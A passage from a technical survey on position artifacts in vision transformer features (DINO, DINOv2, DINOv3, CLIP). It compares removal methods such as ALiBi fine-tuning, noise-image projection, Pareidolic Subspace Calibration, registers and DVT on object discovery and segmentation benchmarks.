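*What DINO saw*, by a team that segments microscope images of materials, tested how widespread such patterns are. A cross-section of a battery electrode or an alloy often looks statistically the same everywhere, so its features should not vary with position as those of a photograph do.

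The team trained linear models on the patch features to predict a ramp, a value that rises from 0 to 1 across the image. The ramps ran from left to right, from top to bottom, diagonally or outwards from the centre. The team trained each model on about 2.5 percent of an image's patches and tested it on the rest. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

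In the small DINOv2 with registers, predictions from all entries of the vector consistently scored 0.8 or more. A few single entries were almost pure ramps, and they were the same entries in a satellite photograph and in a micrograph of a nickel alloy. Scores were low when the target was random noise instead of a ramp, so the models were not simply fitting chance patterns.

The following scores are for predicting row and column together, averaged over 100 images of each kind.

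| Model | Training | Micrographs | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | Self-supervised | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2-B | Self-supervised | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3-S+ | Self-supervised | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MAE-B | Self-supervised | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Self-supervised, then segmentation masks | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| DeiT-B | Labels | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| CLIP-B | Captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA-02-B | CLIP's features | 0.09 | −0.10 |
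| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

A model's training method predicts its score much better than its positional encoding does. DINOv3 and EVA-02 both use rotary embeddings, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. CLIP's low score is consistent with the weak link to position that Yang and colleagues measured in CLIP, and with DVT's poor results on CLIP-like models.

The directions are also partly the same from image to image, which all the methods in this group require. For the small DINOv2, a predictor trained on one micrograph scored 0.80 on other patches of that image, 0.59 on a different micrograph and 0.49 on a photograph of a texture.

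DINOv3's high score is surprising because rotary embeddings encode only the relative positions of patches. To test whether they can still produce a ramp, the team trained a single attention layer to turn a fixed grid of random values into row and column coordinates. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, but failed with no encoding and with ALiBi, which biases attention by distance.

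The ramps in single entries weaken towards the output in DINOv2, which adds its positional embeddings once, at the input. They strengthen in DINOv3, which applies its rotary embeddings in every layer. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system for operating an electron microscope, reports the same trend for DINOv3 using a different measure. Averaged over 45 micrographs, the similarity between a patch and others near the same part of the frame increased in later layers.

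Position can account for little of the variance in the features even when $R^2$ is high, because a regression can give a large weight to a low-variance direction that encodes position. On micrographs, DINO's $R^2$ is nearly as high as DINOv2's, yet LOST and TokenCut work well on DINO features.

### Why deletion failed, and a fine-tuned alternative

The team set the four most ramp-like entries of the small DINOv2's features to zero, but $R^2$ fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. Position could still be read from combinations of the other entries. DVT's trained denoiser lowered $R^2$ to 0.80. It weakened the left-to-right ramp but made the top-to-bottom ramp more prominent.

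Changing the input worked no better. The team tiled and enlarged the learned positional embeddings to make them more uniform, but this either damaged the features or left visible effects at the edges. Earlier work had averaged features over flips and rotations, which helped somewhat but could not remove patterns symmetrical about the centre, because they look the same after every flip.

The team therefore turned to fine-tuning, so the resulting models are not training-free. They set DINOv2's positional embeddings to zero and added ALiBi to every attention layer. For the token at position $i$, the attention weights become

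$$\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} - m\,D_{ij}\right)$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $m$ is fixed at 1. Distances wrap around, so that a patch on the left edge is next to one on the right edge. Every patch then has the same set of distances to the others. Without wrapping, a corner patch would be further from the rest than a central one, and the model could use that difference to recover position.

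The fine-tuned model learned to reproduce the original model's features on COCO images, with the four worst entries set to zero. The targets were still biased, but the new encoding made it hard for the model to copy that bias. A control run with sinusoidal embeddings relearned the ramps from the same targets, so fine-tuning alone does not remove them. Another run, with no positional encoding, avoided the ramps but confused identical-looking patches that belonged to different objects.

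On micrographs, $R^2$ fell to −0.06 for DINOv2 and −0.31 for DINOv3. DINOv2's linear probing scores hardly changed, going from 76.2 to 76.9 mIoU on VOC 2012 and from 24.0 to 23.9 on ADE20k. The benefit appeared when labels were scarce. The team trained a classifier on five micrographs of a nickel alloy, using a few computer-drawn scribbles as labels, and tested it on 17 other images. With one scribble per class on each training image, the classifier scored 0.29 mIoU with DINOv2 and 0.57 with the ALiBi version. With more scribbles, the best scores were 0.69 for DINOv2 and 0.75 for the ALiBi version. A classifier trained on little data can wrongly use position to identify the material, and more data corrects this.

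On a 1,500-pixel square image, an attention pass in the ALiBi model needs 765 megabytes of memory instead of 240, because the program stores the distance between every pair of patches. At high resolutions, the model's features for large objects also lose coherence and follow local colour and texture.

### Reading the directions from a noise image

Feeding a model white noise can reveal its position directions without fitting a predictor, much as Yang and colleagues used a zero input to expose the pattern in DINOv2. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues used this method in *INSID3* (March 2026) to match objects between images with DINOv3. They had noticed that a patch on the left of one photograph tended to match patches on the left of another, especially in plain background.

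The correction passes one noise image through the model and applies a singular value decomposition to the resulting patch features. It treats the leading directions as the position subspace and, without any training, projects this same subspace out of the features of every real image.

The team tested the correction on SPair-71k, a set of image pairs with matching points marked, such as the left ear of two different cats. The score is the share of points that the model places within a set distance of the correct location. At the loosest distance setting, the correction raised the base-size DINOv3 from 59.8 to 66.4 percent. Across all three model sizes and four distance settings, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 points. As the team deleted more directions, segmentation improved at first and then got worse because deletion began to remove content.

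Cuttano and colleagues use the corrected features only to compare different images. To group patches within an image, they use the original features, because neighbouring patches often belong together and position information helps group them.

Other teams soon adopted the correction. *DINO-KNN* (2026) computes the directions once and reuses them for every dataset. *Lens* (2026), a search system for satellite images, measures them on a constant image. It stores the corrected features of a whole collection in one index, so the directions can't depend on any particular picture. *REBASE* (2026) instead removes the directions shared by the background patches of a reference image, and estimates them again for each task.

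Hu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FoRIS*, argue against always removing position information. In chest scans, the lungs are always in about the same place, so position helps identify them. Their method compares the labelled object in the reference image with the average feature of the new image and applies the correction only if the similarity is below 0.8. However, correction can help on medical images too. When Cuttano and colleagues added theirs to an existing segmentation method, its score on chest X-rays rose from 56.1 to 60.0 mIoU.

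### Calibrating the directions instead of deleting them

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues introduced Pareidolic Subspace Calibration (PSC), which also measures its directions on white noise but shrinks them instead of deleting them. Pareidolia is the human tendency to see faces and other patterns in random shapes. The team calls the pattern that a model produces on noise its template, and the directions that carry it the pareidolic subspace. PSC corrects the final keys, which TokenCut compares, and it chooses the number of directions automatically:

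1. Create a noise image of 448 by 448 pixels, with every colour value drawn independently.
2. Run the frozen model on it, collect the final keys of all $N$ patches and subtract their mean.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by the variance $\lambda_k$ of the keys along each.
4. For each direction, place the patches' coordinates on the grid as a map, and test whether neighbouring patches have similar values.
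5. Starting with $v_1$, keep directions until the first one that fails the test. Call the number kept $s$.
6. Calculate a scale for each of these directions, and apply it to the keys of every real image.

The test in step 4 uses Moran's I, a standard measure of spatial correlation. If $c_a$ is the coordinate of patch $a$, then

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}$$

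where $w_{ab}$ is 1 if two patches share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ab}$. Take a strip of four patches with the coordinates −3, −1, 1 and 3. The products of neighbours are 3, −1 and 3, which add up to 5, or 10 when each pair counts in both directions. With $N = 4$, $W = 6$ and a sum of squares of 20, $I$ is 0.33. The same numbers in the order −3, 3, −1, 1 give −0.87. On a large grid, a smooth map scores close to 1 and a random one close to 0.

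PSC converts this value into a score by comparing it with the average for random maps:

$$z = \frac{I + 1/(N-1)}{\sqrt{1/N}}$$

A direction passes if $z$ is at least 3. For a grid of 1,024 patches, this requires an $I$ of only about 0.09, so even fairly weak patterns pass. The rule selects 62 directions (8 percent) in the base-size DINOv2 and 13 (2 percent) in the base-size DINOv3. On real photographs, these directions account for 53 percent of the variance in DINOv2 and 65 percent in DINOv3.

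The scale for direction $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{median}_{k>s}\,\lambda_k}{\lambda_j}}$$

If a direction has a variance of 100 and the median variance of the remaining directions is 1, the scale is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$. A key's coordinate of 20 along that direction becomes 2. The formula uses a square root because variance grows with the square of the coordinates, so multiplying every coordinate by 0.1 multiplies the variance by 0.01, reducing it from 100 to the median of 1.

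With the selected directions as the columns of $V$, the corrected key is

$$\tilde f = f - V\,\mathrm{diag}(1-\alpha)\,V^\top f$$

PSC requires one forward pass and one decomposition per model, then a small multiplication for each token. It uses no gradient descent or labels.

### What the calibration restores

The scores below are CorLoc with TokenCut on the final keys, before and after PSC.

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO20k |
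|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 40.7 → 63.4 | 45.9 → 68.5 | 36.4 → 54.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 47.7 → 65.4 | 53.8 → 69.7 | 40.4 → 55.6 |
| DINOv2-L | 46.4 → 65.5 | 51.7 → 70.2 | 38.8 → 57.2 |
| DINOv3-S | 39.6 → 65.4 | 46.0 → 70.6 | 29.0 → 54.2 |
| DINOv3-B | 42.5 → 68.1 | 47.5 → 73.4 | 27.0 → 58.7 |
| DINOv3-L | 39.9 → 63.2 | 45.7 → 66.2 | 27.2 → 54.5 |
| DINO-B, unmodified | 68.7 | 72.3 | 59.0 |

Every model gained at least 15 points on every dataset. The corrected models mostly came close to the 2021 DINO without passing it, and the corrected base-size DINOv3 beat it only on VOC 2012. The team selected TokenCut's similarity threshold on VOC 2007, but the gains were about as large on the other two datasets.

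In the typical failure that PSC corrects, TokenCut misses the object and draws a box that runs along two borders of the image and covers at least 40 percent of it. With the unmodified features, this happened on 34 to 58 percent of the VOC 2007 images, depending on the model. After PSC, it happened on 3 to 17 percent. When the team ran TokenCut on 50 noise images, the unmodified base-size DINOv3 gave the same box all 50 times, and DINOv2 gave the same box 46 times. DINO's boxes varied with the noise.

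The largest gains were in video, where the task is to separate the moving object from the background without labels. On the DAVIS dataset, the overlap between predicted and true masks rose from 18.6 to 78.5 percent for the large DINOv3, slightly above DINO's 77.6. The same model gained least in saliency detection, the task of finding the most prominent object in a photograph. Its main score on the ECSSD dataset rose from 69.2 to 73.0, still far below DINO's 86.8.

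On VOC 2007, all six models scored lower with PSC-corrected output tokens than with PSC-corrected keys. Correcting the output tokens raised the small DINOv2's score only from 51.7 to 53.5, but it raised the base-size DINOv3's by 10.3 points and the large DINOv2's by 18.7.

An even simpler method worked for DINOv3, where the template is concentrated in some of the last layer's attention heads. The team ran TokenCut on only the keys of the head with the smallest share of the template, which can be chosen without labels. On held-out test images from VOC 2007, the base-size model scored 71.5 with this method, compared with 67.8 using all heads after PSC. The small and large models did about as well as with PSC. In DINOv2, the template is spread over every head, and no single head was an adequate substitute.

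### Random directions and a transplanted template

Lin and colleagues varied the directions and the noise image to test whether shrinking any large part of the features might help. The scores are CorLoc on VOC 2007.

| What PSC shrinks | DINOv2-B | DINOv3-B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Directions chosen by Moran's I (62 and 13) | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| First 4 directions | 43.2 | 65.2 |
| First 16 directions | 59.4 | 67.7 |
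| First 64 directions | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Random directions (62 and 13) | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| Directions measured on pink noise | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| Directions measured on a grey image | 66.1 | 60.4 |

Shrinking random directions made no difference to DINOv3 and lowered DINOv2's score by nearly eight points, so the gain depends on choosing the right ones. No fixed number suits both models, since shrinking a few is enough for DINOv3, but shrinking only the first four in DINOv2 is worse than shrinking none. On a plain grey image, the rule accepts about 250 directions in either model, because without noise even minor directions form smooth maps. Using a grey image instead of white noise hardly affects DINOv2 but lowers DINOv3's score by almost eight points. There is therefore more reason to limit the number of directions in methods that measure position on a constant image, as *Lens* does.

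These results show that the selected directions contribute to the failure, but not that they could cause it alone. To test this, the team added the base-size DINOv3's template, which is its response to noise within the pareidolic subspace, to the final keys of DINO, whose object discovery works. They resized the template to each photograph's grid. DINO's score fell steadily as they increased the template's strength. When the template accounted for about the same share of the variance as in DINOv3, DINO performed no better than DINOv3.

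In a control, the team shuffled the template's values among the patches, which destroyed the smooth waves but kept their directions and strength. At the same share of the variance, the shuffled template harmed object discovery as much as the original. The harm therefore comes from a large amount of variance unrelated to the objects rather than from the pattern's smoothness, which is still useful for recognising the directions on noise. The transplant shows that DINOv3's template is strong enough to cause the failure, though other strong disturbances could do the same.

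### Why linear probing does not change

PSC had no effect on linear probing. The base-size DINOv3 scored 51.7 mIoU on ADE20k with and without it. An example with three patches illustrates how the same correction can determine the result of object discovery without affecting a linear classifier. Each patch has two numbers, a position coordinate and a content value that is positive for a dog and negative for grass.

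| Patch | Raw feature | After scaling the first number by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, left side | (−10, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Dog, right side | (10, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Grass, left side | (−10, −2) | (−1, −2) |

With the raw features, the cosine similarity is −0.92 between the two dog patches and 0.92 between the dog and the grass on the left. TokenCut links patches with a similarity of at least 0.2, so it joins the dog to the grass beside it and separates the two halves of the dog. After scaling, the similarity is 0.6 between the two dog patches and −0.6 between the dog and the grass, so TokenCut links the two dog patches.

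A linear classifier with the weights (0, 1) uses only the second number, so it identifies the dog correctly in both cases. A classifier that also uses position can produce the same score after scaling if its position weight is larger. For example, the weights (0.3, 1) give the first patch's raw features a score of −3 + 2 = −1, and the weights (3, 1) give the scaled patch the same score.

This holds for any invertible linear change. If $\tilde f = Sf$ with $S = I - V\,\mathrm{diag}(1-\alpha)\,V^\top$, then

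$$w \cdot f = (S^{-1}w) \cdot \tilde f$$

for any weights $w$, because $S$ is symmetric and no scale is zero. Every linear classifier on the raw features has an exact counterpart on the corrected ones. Training could still find a different solution, for example if it penalises large weights, but the ADE20k score suggests that this made no practical difference. Cosine similarity has no weights that could compensate, so scaling changes its results directly.

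ImageNet accuracy also stayed the same, at 77.2 percent with a linear classifier and 69.9 percent with nearest neighbours. The equation does not explain the nearest-neighbour result, because that method depends on distances. Accuracy probably held there because classification compares whole images, so a pattern that varies from patch to patch matters little.

Invertibility also preserves the position information for later modules that need it, such as an object detector. RASA and the correction in *INSID3* delete their directions entirely, so no later layer can recover the information in them.

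### Training with and without a patch-level loss

*What DINO saw* did not explain why self-supervised models carry so much position information. To see whether the training objective was the reason, Lin and colleagues first extended their comparison of DINO and iBOT to 24 released models from 11 families. For each model, they measured how much of the keys' response recurred across eight noise images. In the last layer, the recurring share was 8 to 24 percent in models trained only with a loss on the whole image, such as DINO and MoCo v3, and 48 to 96 percent in models whose training included a loss on individual patches.

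About a third of the way through the layers, the recurring share averages about 72 percent in both groups. It then falls in the models with only an image-level loss and stays high in the others. DINO therefore forms a template too, but the template mostly fades before the output.

DINO's image-level loss acts only on the CLS token, so no patch token has a target of its own. iBOT adds the patch-level loss. It hides some of the patches from the student network, while the teacher network sees the whole crop. At each hidden patch, the student has to predict the teacher's output:

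$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\sum_k p^{\text{teacher}}_{i,k}\,\log p^{\text{student}}_{i,k}$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden patches, and $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that a network gives to category $k$ for patch $i$, where the network learns the categories during training. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to the same categories as the teacher. The student doesn't receive the hidden patches, so it has to predict their categories from the visible surroundings and from each patch's position. The team thinks this trains strong priors about what appears at each position, and that noise exposes these priors because it contains no evidence against them.

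Released models differ in many ways besides the loss, so the team trained two small vision transformers from scratch on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both runs lasted 100 epochs and used the same data order, image alterations and random seed. One used only DINO's loss, and the other added iBOT's patch loss. By the tenth epoch, the model with the patch loss had a much stronger template in its last layer, and it remained stronger for the rest of training. At the end, that model's CorLoc on VOC 2007 was 5.6 points lower, but its nearest-neighbour classification accuracy was higher, at 69.7 percent compared with 66.3.

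A second experiment tested whether removing the patch loss reverses the effect. The team trained the released small iBOT model for another 20,000 steps, once with the patch loss and once without it. Without the loss, the template weakened greatly within the first half of the run. The model that kept the loss finished 8.4 points lower in CorLoc.

The two experiments are good evidence that patch-level training keeps the template strong, since the effect appears when the patch loss is added and fades when it is removed. However, each experiment compared one pair of runs, using one small architecture and a small dataset. Only the runs with the patch loss also hid patches from the student, so the effect could come from the loss, the masking, or both.

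Cuttano and colleagues had suspected that DINOv3's strong position effects came from Gram anchoring, a part of its training that keeps the similarities between patches stable, because they saw much weaker effects in DINOv2. But iBOT and DINOv2 have a strong template without Gram anchoring, so it cannot be necessary for one. It may still have contributed to the especially high share in DINOv3, but the controlled runs did not test this.

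## The methods compared on the same models

Most results so far come from the teams that built the methods, and each team chose its own models, tasks and settings. Two comparisons apply several methods to the same models. The PSC team ran one on object discovery, and the PH-Reg team ran the other on open-vocabulary segmentation. Neither team could check the cleaned features against a correct answer, because nobody knows exactly what a clean feature map should contain.

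### No ground truth for a clean feature map

Vision transformer features have no clean original, as Yang and colleagues noted, so researchers can't test artifact removal the way they would test a photo denoiser, by adding noise to a clean photograph and measuring how much of the original returns. They rely instead on indirect measures, each of which can miss an artifact or count lost content as an improvement. For example, replacing every patch token with the average of all the tokens would remove every outlier, all correlation with position and all visible noise, but the features would be useless for locating anything.

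Norms reveal only artifacts with unusual lengths. They miss the position patterns in the base-size DINOv2, and a search for long vectors also misses the short artifact vectors in CLIP. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UniRefiner*, therefore count any token that fails to describe the content at its own location. They look for three types:

- A fixed-pattern token closely resembles some token from an unrelated image.
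- A global-proxy token describes the whole scene. To find one, the team joins the image to an unrelated one and checks whether the token resembles tokens from the other half.
- An attention hijackee receives little attention from other tokens, while content from more distinctive patches gradually overwrites its own.

By this count, more than 40 percent of the tokens in EVA-CLIP-8B, a very large relative of CLIP, are faulty. The figure depends heavily on the tests. Two unrelated photographs can both contain sky, so a token that correctly describes sky may count as a fixed pattern. A plain patch may also receive little attention because it is uninformative.

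Correlation with position would not detect PSC's effect at all, although PSC raises CorLoc by up to 31.7 points. Lin and colleagues point out that an invertible linear map, such as PSC, does not change how well a linear model can predict position.

A similarity map colours each patch by its cosine similarity to one chosen patch. It can show whether an object stands out from its background, but the result depends on the image and the chosen patch (Yang and colleagues used the central one). Blurred features can also produce a smooth map. Shi and colleagues compare patches with the CLS token instead, because training aligns that token with the labels or captions. However, their box test uses only the best-matching patch, so it provides little information about the rest of the grid.

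Task scores measure what users care about, but a trained layer can compensate for an artifact, and a score can rise for reasons other than artifact removal. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned EVA-CLIP-8B on 5,000 images and raised its ADE20k score by 9.4 points to 51.9 mIoU, above the giant DINOv2's 49.1. Their training targets came from enlarged crops, so some of the gain may reflect finer detail rather than fewer artifacts.

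Models trained with registers are also an imperfect reference. In an open-vocabulary segmentation test on VOC, *OVS-DINO* (2026) reports 62.9 mIoU for the base-size DINOv2 with registers and 64.0 without them. Registers have few outliers to remove at this size, and the two models come from separate training runs. Matching trained registers is therefore a useful goal only for models and tasks where registers help.

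### TokenCut on the final keys

Lin and colleagues applied PSC and earlier methods to the same DINOv2 and DINOv3 models and ran TokenCut on the final keys. Trained registers required separate checkpoints. Object-DINO, the method that selects attention heads from several layers, also used its own combination of queries, keys and values. The CorLoc scores for DINOv2-L are:

| Features | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO20k |
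|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.4 | 51.7 | 38.8 |
| Trained registers | 58.9 | 63.0 | 48.2 |
| DVT | 44.1 | 49.4 | 37.3 |
| Test-time register | 49.2 | 53.7 | 41.9 |
| RASA | 49.2 | 54.4 | 41.1 |
| Object-DINO | 43.0 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| PSC | 65.5 | 70.2 | 57.2 |
| Control: leading directions of photographs deleted | 27.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Control: all directions whitened | 39.4 | 42.6 | 35.9 |

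PSC beats trained registers by 6.6 to 9.0 points. The test-time register targets outliers and RASA targets position, but each adds 2.8 points on VOC 2007. The comparison does not include a test-time register combined with a position correction, which would be informative because DINOv2-L has both faults.

The two controls test whether cruder changes to the keys would work as well as PSC. One applies principal component analysis to the keys of real photographs and deletes as many leading directions as PSC shrinks. On photographs, those directions can also encode the difference between object and background, so deleting them can remove the object. The other control, whitening, gives every direction the same variance. This shrinks dominant position patterns but also magnifies minor directions that may contain mostly noise.

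The same comparison on VOC 2007 for the other five models shows how much the results depend on the model:

| Features | DINOv2-S | DINOv2-B | DINOv3-S | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 40.7 | 47.7 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 39.9 |
| Trained registers | 43.3 | 49.0 | built in | built in | built in |
| DVT | 42.5 | 40.2 | – | – | – |
| RASA | 45.3 | 49.6 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| Object-DINO | 42.0 | 46.9 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 40.0 |
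| PSC | 63.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Control: leading directions deleted | 32.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 59.1 | 41.4 |
| Control: whitened | 44.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 40.8 | 42.9 |

Trained registers add 12.5 points to the large DINOv2 but only 2.6 to the small one and 1.3 to the base one. This fits Darcet and colleagues' finding that outliers appear in DINOv2 only at the large size and above.

Each control scores below the unmodified keys on four of the six models. On DINOv3-B, though, deleting the leading directions of photographs raises the score from 42.5 to 59.1, more than RASA does. PSC's directions account for most of the variance on photographs in this model, so the two sets of directions probably overlap heavily. This control also differs from PSC by taking its directions from photographs and by deleting them entirely rather than shrinking them. Shrinking the photograph directions with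 PSC's formula would have isolated the benefit of measuring on noise.

### Test-time registers under LOST and TokenCut

Jiang and colleagues reported that a test-time register nearly matched trained registers in object discovery. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it fell far short. Both teams used DINOv2-L and VOC 2007:

| | LOST, best features | TokenCut, final keys |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.2 | 46.4 |
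| Test-time register | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| Trained registers | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Share of the gap closed | 90% | 22% |

With TokenCut, the share is 18 percent on VOC 2012 and 33 percent on COCO20k.

The test-time register adds 21.6 points in one test and 2.8 in the TokenCut test. Most of this 18.8-point difference comes from the unmodified model, which scores 14.2 points higher in the TokenCut test. The other 4.6 points come from the edited model, which scores lower there. Several differences between the protocols could explain these changes in score.

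Jiang and colleagues reported the best of 12 combinations of feature type and layer for each model, while Lin and colleagues used only the final keys. The choice of features can matter more than the cleaning. With TokenCut, the unmodified DINOv2-S scores 40.7 on its final keys and 51.7 on its output tokens. That 11-point difference exceeds the gain from every method except PSC on the keys. For DINOv2-L, the output tokens are worse, at 36.8. Searching over features can therefore avoid a fault that a fixed choice exposes, but finding the best score requires labelled boxes.

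The constant that Jiang and colleagues added to the dot products may also matter. If all the vectors share a large common component, nearly every dot product is positive, so LOST's links between patches carry little information. Adding a negative constant can restore the contrast. TokenCut's similarity threshold is comparable, but long vectors affect a threshold on cosine similarity differently from a constant added to dot products.

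The grouping methods also differ in how they react to outliers. A single outlier can mislead LOST's choice of seed. TokenCut has no seed, though outliers that resemble one another could still form a group. The scores are consistent with LOST being more sensitive to outliers. The unmodified model scores 14.2 points higher in the TokenCut test than in the LOST test, compared with only 2.7 points higher for the model with trained registers. But the features also differed between the tests, and neither team ran both grouping methods on the same keys, so the published scores cannot show how much of the difference comes from the grouping method and how much from the features.

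Trained registers may have a further advantage in the TokenCut test because the retrained model has a weaker recurring position pattern as well as fewer outliers, whereas a test-time register targets only the outliers. In the white-noise test by Lin and colleagues, the recurring pattern made up 78 percent of the response in DINOv2-L but 56 percent in the version with registers. The weaker pattern cannot be the whole explanation, because the recurring share is also much lower in the small and base models with registers, yet their scores barely improve.

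Object-DINO's results also depend on the protocol. Its developers reported a 9.5-point gain for DINOv2 on VOC 2007, but in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it changed the three DINOv2 models' scores by −3.4 to +1.3 points.

### What the test favours

DVT raised DINOv2-B's score from 30.8 to 58.0 in the LOST test by Yang and colleagues, which used the lengths of the output vectors. But it lowered the same model's score from 47.7 to 40.2 in the TokenCut test, which used keys.

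Yang and colleagues trained DVT's denoiser on the output of the last layer. They warn that it does not clean intermediate features and that users who need other layers might have to train a separate denoiser for each. The final keys are intermediate features, because the last layer computes them before its output. Lin and colleagues reported DVT's results on keys to test all the methods the same way, but this is weak evidence of how well DVT works in its intended use. They also tested PSC on output tokens, where it raised DINOv2-B's score from 42.1 to 52.1, but did not test DVT there.

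PSC has the opposite advantage, because Lin and colleagues designed it for the final keys that TokenCut compares. They also ran the comparison. PSC's lead is probably too large for small differences in settings to explain, but the ranking on this measure may not hold for dense features in general.

In further tests by the same team, PSC also helped methods other than TokenCut. One method draws a box around the patches that receive most of the CLS token's attention. PSC raised its score on VOC 2007 from 14.4 to 48.8 with DINOv2-B and from 24.0 to 49.6 with DINOv3-B. Another method, LaVG, finds object masks from feature similarities and names them with CLIP. Its score rose from 56.8 to 62.4 mIoU with DINOv2-B and from 44.8 to 61.8 with DINOv3-B. When the team grouped the keys of all VOC 2012 images into 21 clusters, PSC raised DINOv2-B from 2.6 to 9.2 mIoU, which is still very poor. The team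 tested no other cleaning method in these ways.

### Open-vocabulary segmentation with CLIP

*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* compares PH-Reg with DVT on open-vocabulary segmentation, using OpenAI's base-size CLIP. This task trains no new layer, so it is sensitive to any change in how the patch tokens align with CLIP's text vectors. MaskCLIP, SCLIP, ClearCLIP and NACLIP extract patch features from CLIP's last layer without training. The scores are mIoU, and the last column averages eight benchmarks.

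| Method | VOC 2012 with background | COCO-Object | Cityscapes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 49.27 | 26.94 | 28.33 | 32.21 |
| MaskCLIP with DVT | 44.29 | 20.89 | 30.89 | 30.96 |
| NACLIP | 58.88 | 33.15 | 35.48 | 39.41 |
| NACLIP with DVT | 60.25 | 32.89 | 36.31 | 39.91 |
| SCLIP | 59.62 | 33.52 | 32.34 | 39.04 |
| ClearCLIP | 59.76 | 32.77 | 30.04 | 39.52 |
| PH-Reg | 63.01 | 35.27 | 37.17 | 41.85 |

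The paper prints an average of 40.08 for SCLIP, but its eight scores average 39.04.

DVT lowers MaskCLIP's average by 1.25 points and raises NACLIP's by 0.50. As with linear probing, the PH-Reg paper attributes DVT's weak results to its assumption that artifacts stay at fixed positions, and it traces this assumption to DVT's residual predictor. In DVT, however, the assumption applies to the artifact field, and the residual predictor handles what a fixed pattern cannot describe.

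Another factor may be how DVT affects the background class. Three of the eight benchmarks include one, and MaskCLIP's entire average loss comes from those three, mainly VOC 2012 and COCO-Object. Across the other five, DVT raises MaskCLIP's average by 0.28 points. DVT can recover an image's content only up to a constant shared by all patches. A trained linear layer can compensate for this shift, but the shift changes the cosine similarity between each patch and each text vector. It could therefore disturb the balance between objects and background without making the feature map look worse. This would not explain why NACLIP, which uses the same CLIP weights, mostly improves.

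PH-Reg has the highest average and the best score on seven of the eight benchmarks. ClearCLIP beats it on VOC 2012 without the background class, by 84.56 to 83.05. PH-Reg gains 2.44 points over NACLIP and 9.64 over MaskCLIP. The gain over NACLIP is the better measure of what averaging and fine-tuning add, because PH-Reg's student learned from a teacher that used NACLIP. The correlation between each text query's heatmap and the true mask is 0.375 for NACLIP, 0.381 with DVT and 0.404 for PH-Reg, which is the same order as on the benchmarks. As with PSC, the team that built the winning method ran the comparison.

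### What each method requires

No published test covers all the methods. The object-discovery comparison omits SINDER and PH-Reg, and the CLIP comparison omits test-time registers and PSC. The last column of the table below therefore draws on all the tests, including those by each method's own team. "Passes" is the number of times the vision transformer runs on each new image after any preparation.

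| Method | Images needed beforehand | Passes per image | Trained parameters | Main target | Tasks with gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVT, fit to one image | None | 768, plus optimisation | None kept | Position artifacts | Nearest-neighbour segmentation |
| DVT, denoiser | 10,000, each denoised first | 1 | One transformer block | Position artifacts | Segmentation, depth in some models, LOST on outputs |
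| SINDER | 30,000 | 1 | Singular values of the model's weights | Outlier tokens | Segmentation, especially without labels |
| Neighbour averaging in CLIP | None, apart from choosing settings | 1 | None | Outlier tokens | Open-vocabulary segmentation |
| SRT | None | One per shifted copy | None | Detail finer than a patch | Depth, segmentation |
| PH-Reg | Flickr30k photographs | 1 | 16 registers, embeddings and last layer | Artifacts that do not move with the content | Segmentation, depth |
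| UniRefiner | 5,000 | 1 | Small matrices added to the model's weights | Any token that misdescribes its location | Segmentation, depth |
| Test-time register | A set of photographs | 1 | None | Outlier tokens | LOST, segmentation in DINOv2, image generation |
| RASA | About 10,000 | 1 | Linear position predictors, folded into the last layer | Position artifacts | Object discovery |
| Projection in *INSID3* | One noise image | 1 | None | Position artifacts | Matching between images |
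| PSC | One noise image | 1 | None | Position artifacts | Object discovery, saliency, video segmentation |

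## What the interventions show about where artifacts come from

Explaining where an artifact comes from requires answering three questions: which component writes it into the features during a forward pass, what determines which patches it lands on, and why training produces a model that does this. Accounts of artifacts often merge these questions, but each needs a different kind of experiment, and removing an artifact may answer only one of them.

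### What a successful removal proves

Editing the forward pass can identify the component that produces the artifacts. Jiang and colleagues used such edits to show that a few neurons control the outliers in OpenCLIP and DINOv2-L. The edits don't explain why these neurons developed that role during training, because the weights were already fixed.

Subtracting a pattern from the finished features is weaker evidence of where the pattern came from. Suppose every patch in the right half of the grid has a feature value that is 5 too high. Subtracting 5 restores the content whether the offset came from a positional embedding, an attention layer that detects the image border, or an MLP that amplified a smaller offset. The success of DVT and PSC shows that much of the position pattern is separable from the content, but it doesn't show that positional embeddings are the pattern's only cause.

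Researchers have to change the training to learn why it produces artifacts, and even then several explanations can remain. For example, adding registers from the start of training prevents outliers. This result is consistent with the model using outlier tokens to store information, but also with it using them only to absorb unused attention.

### Which of the 2023 findings hold in other models

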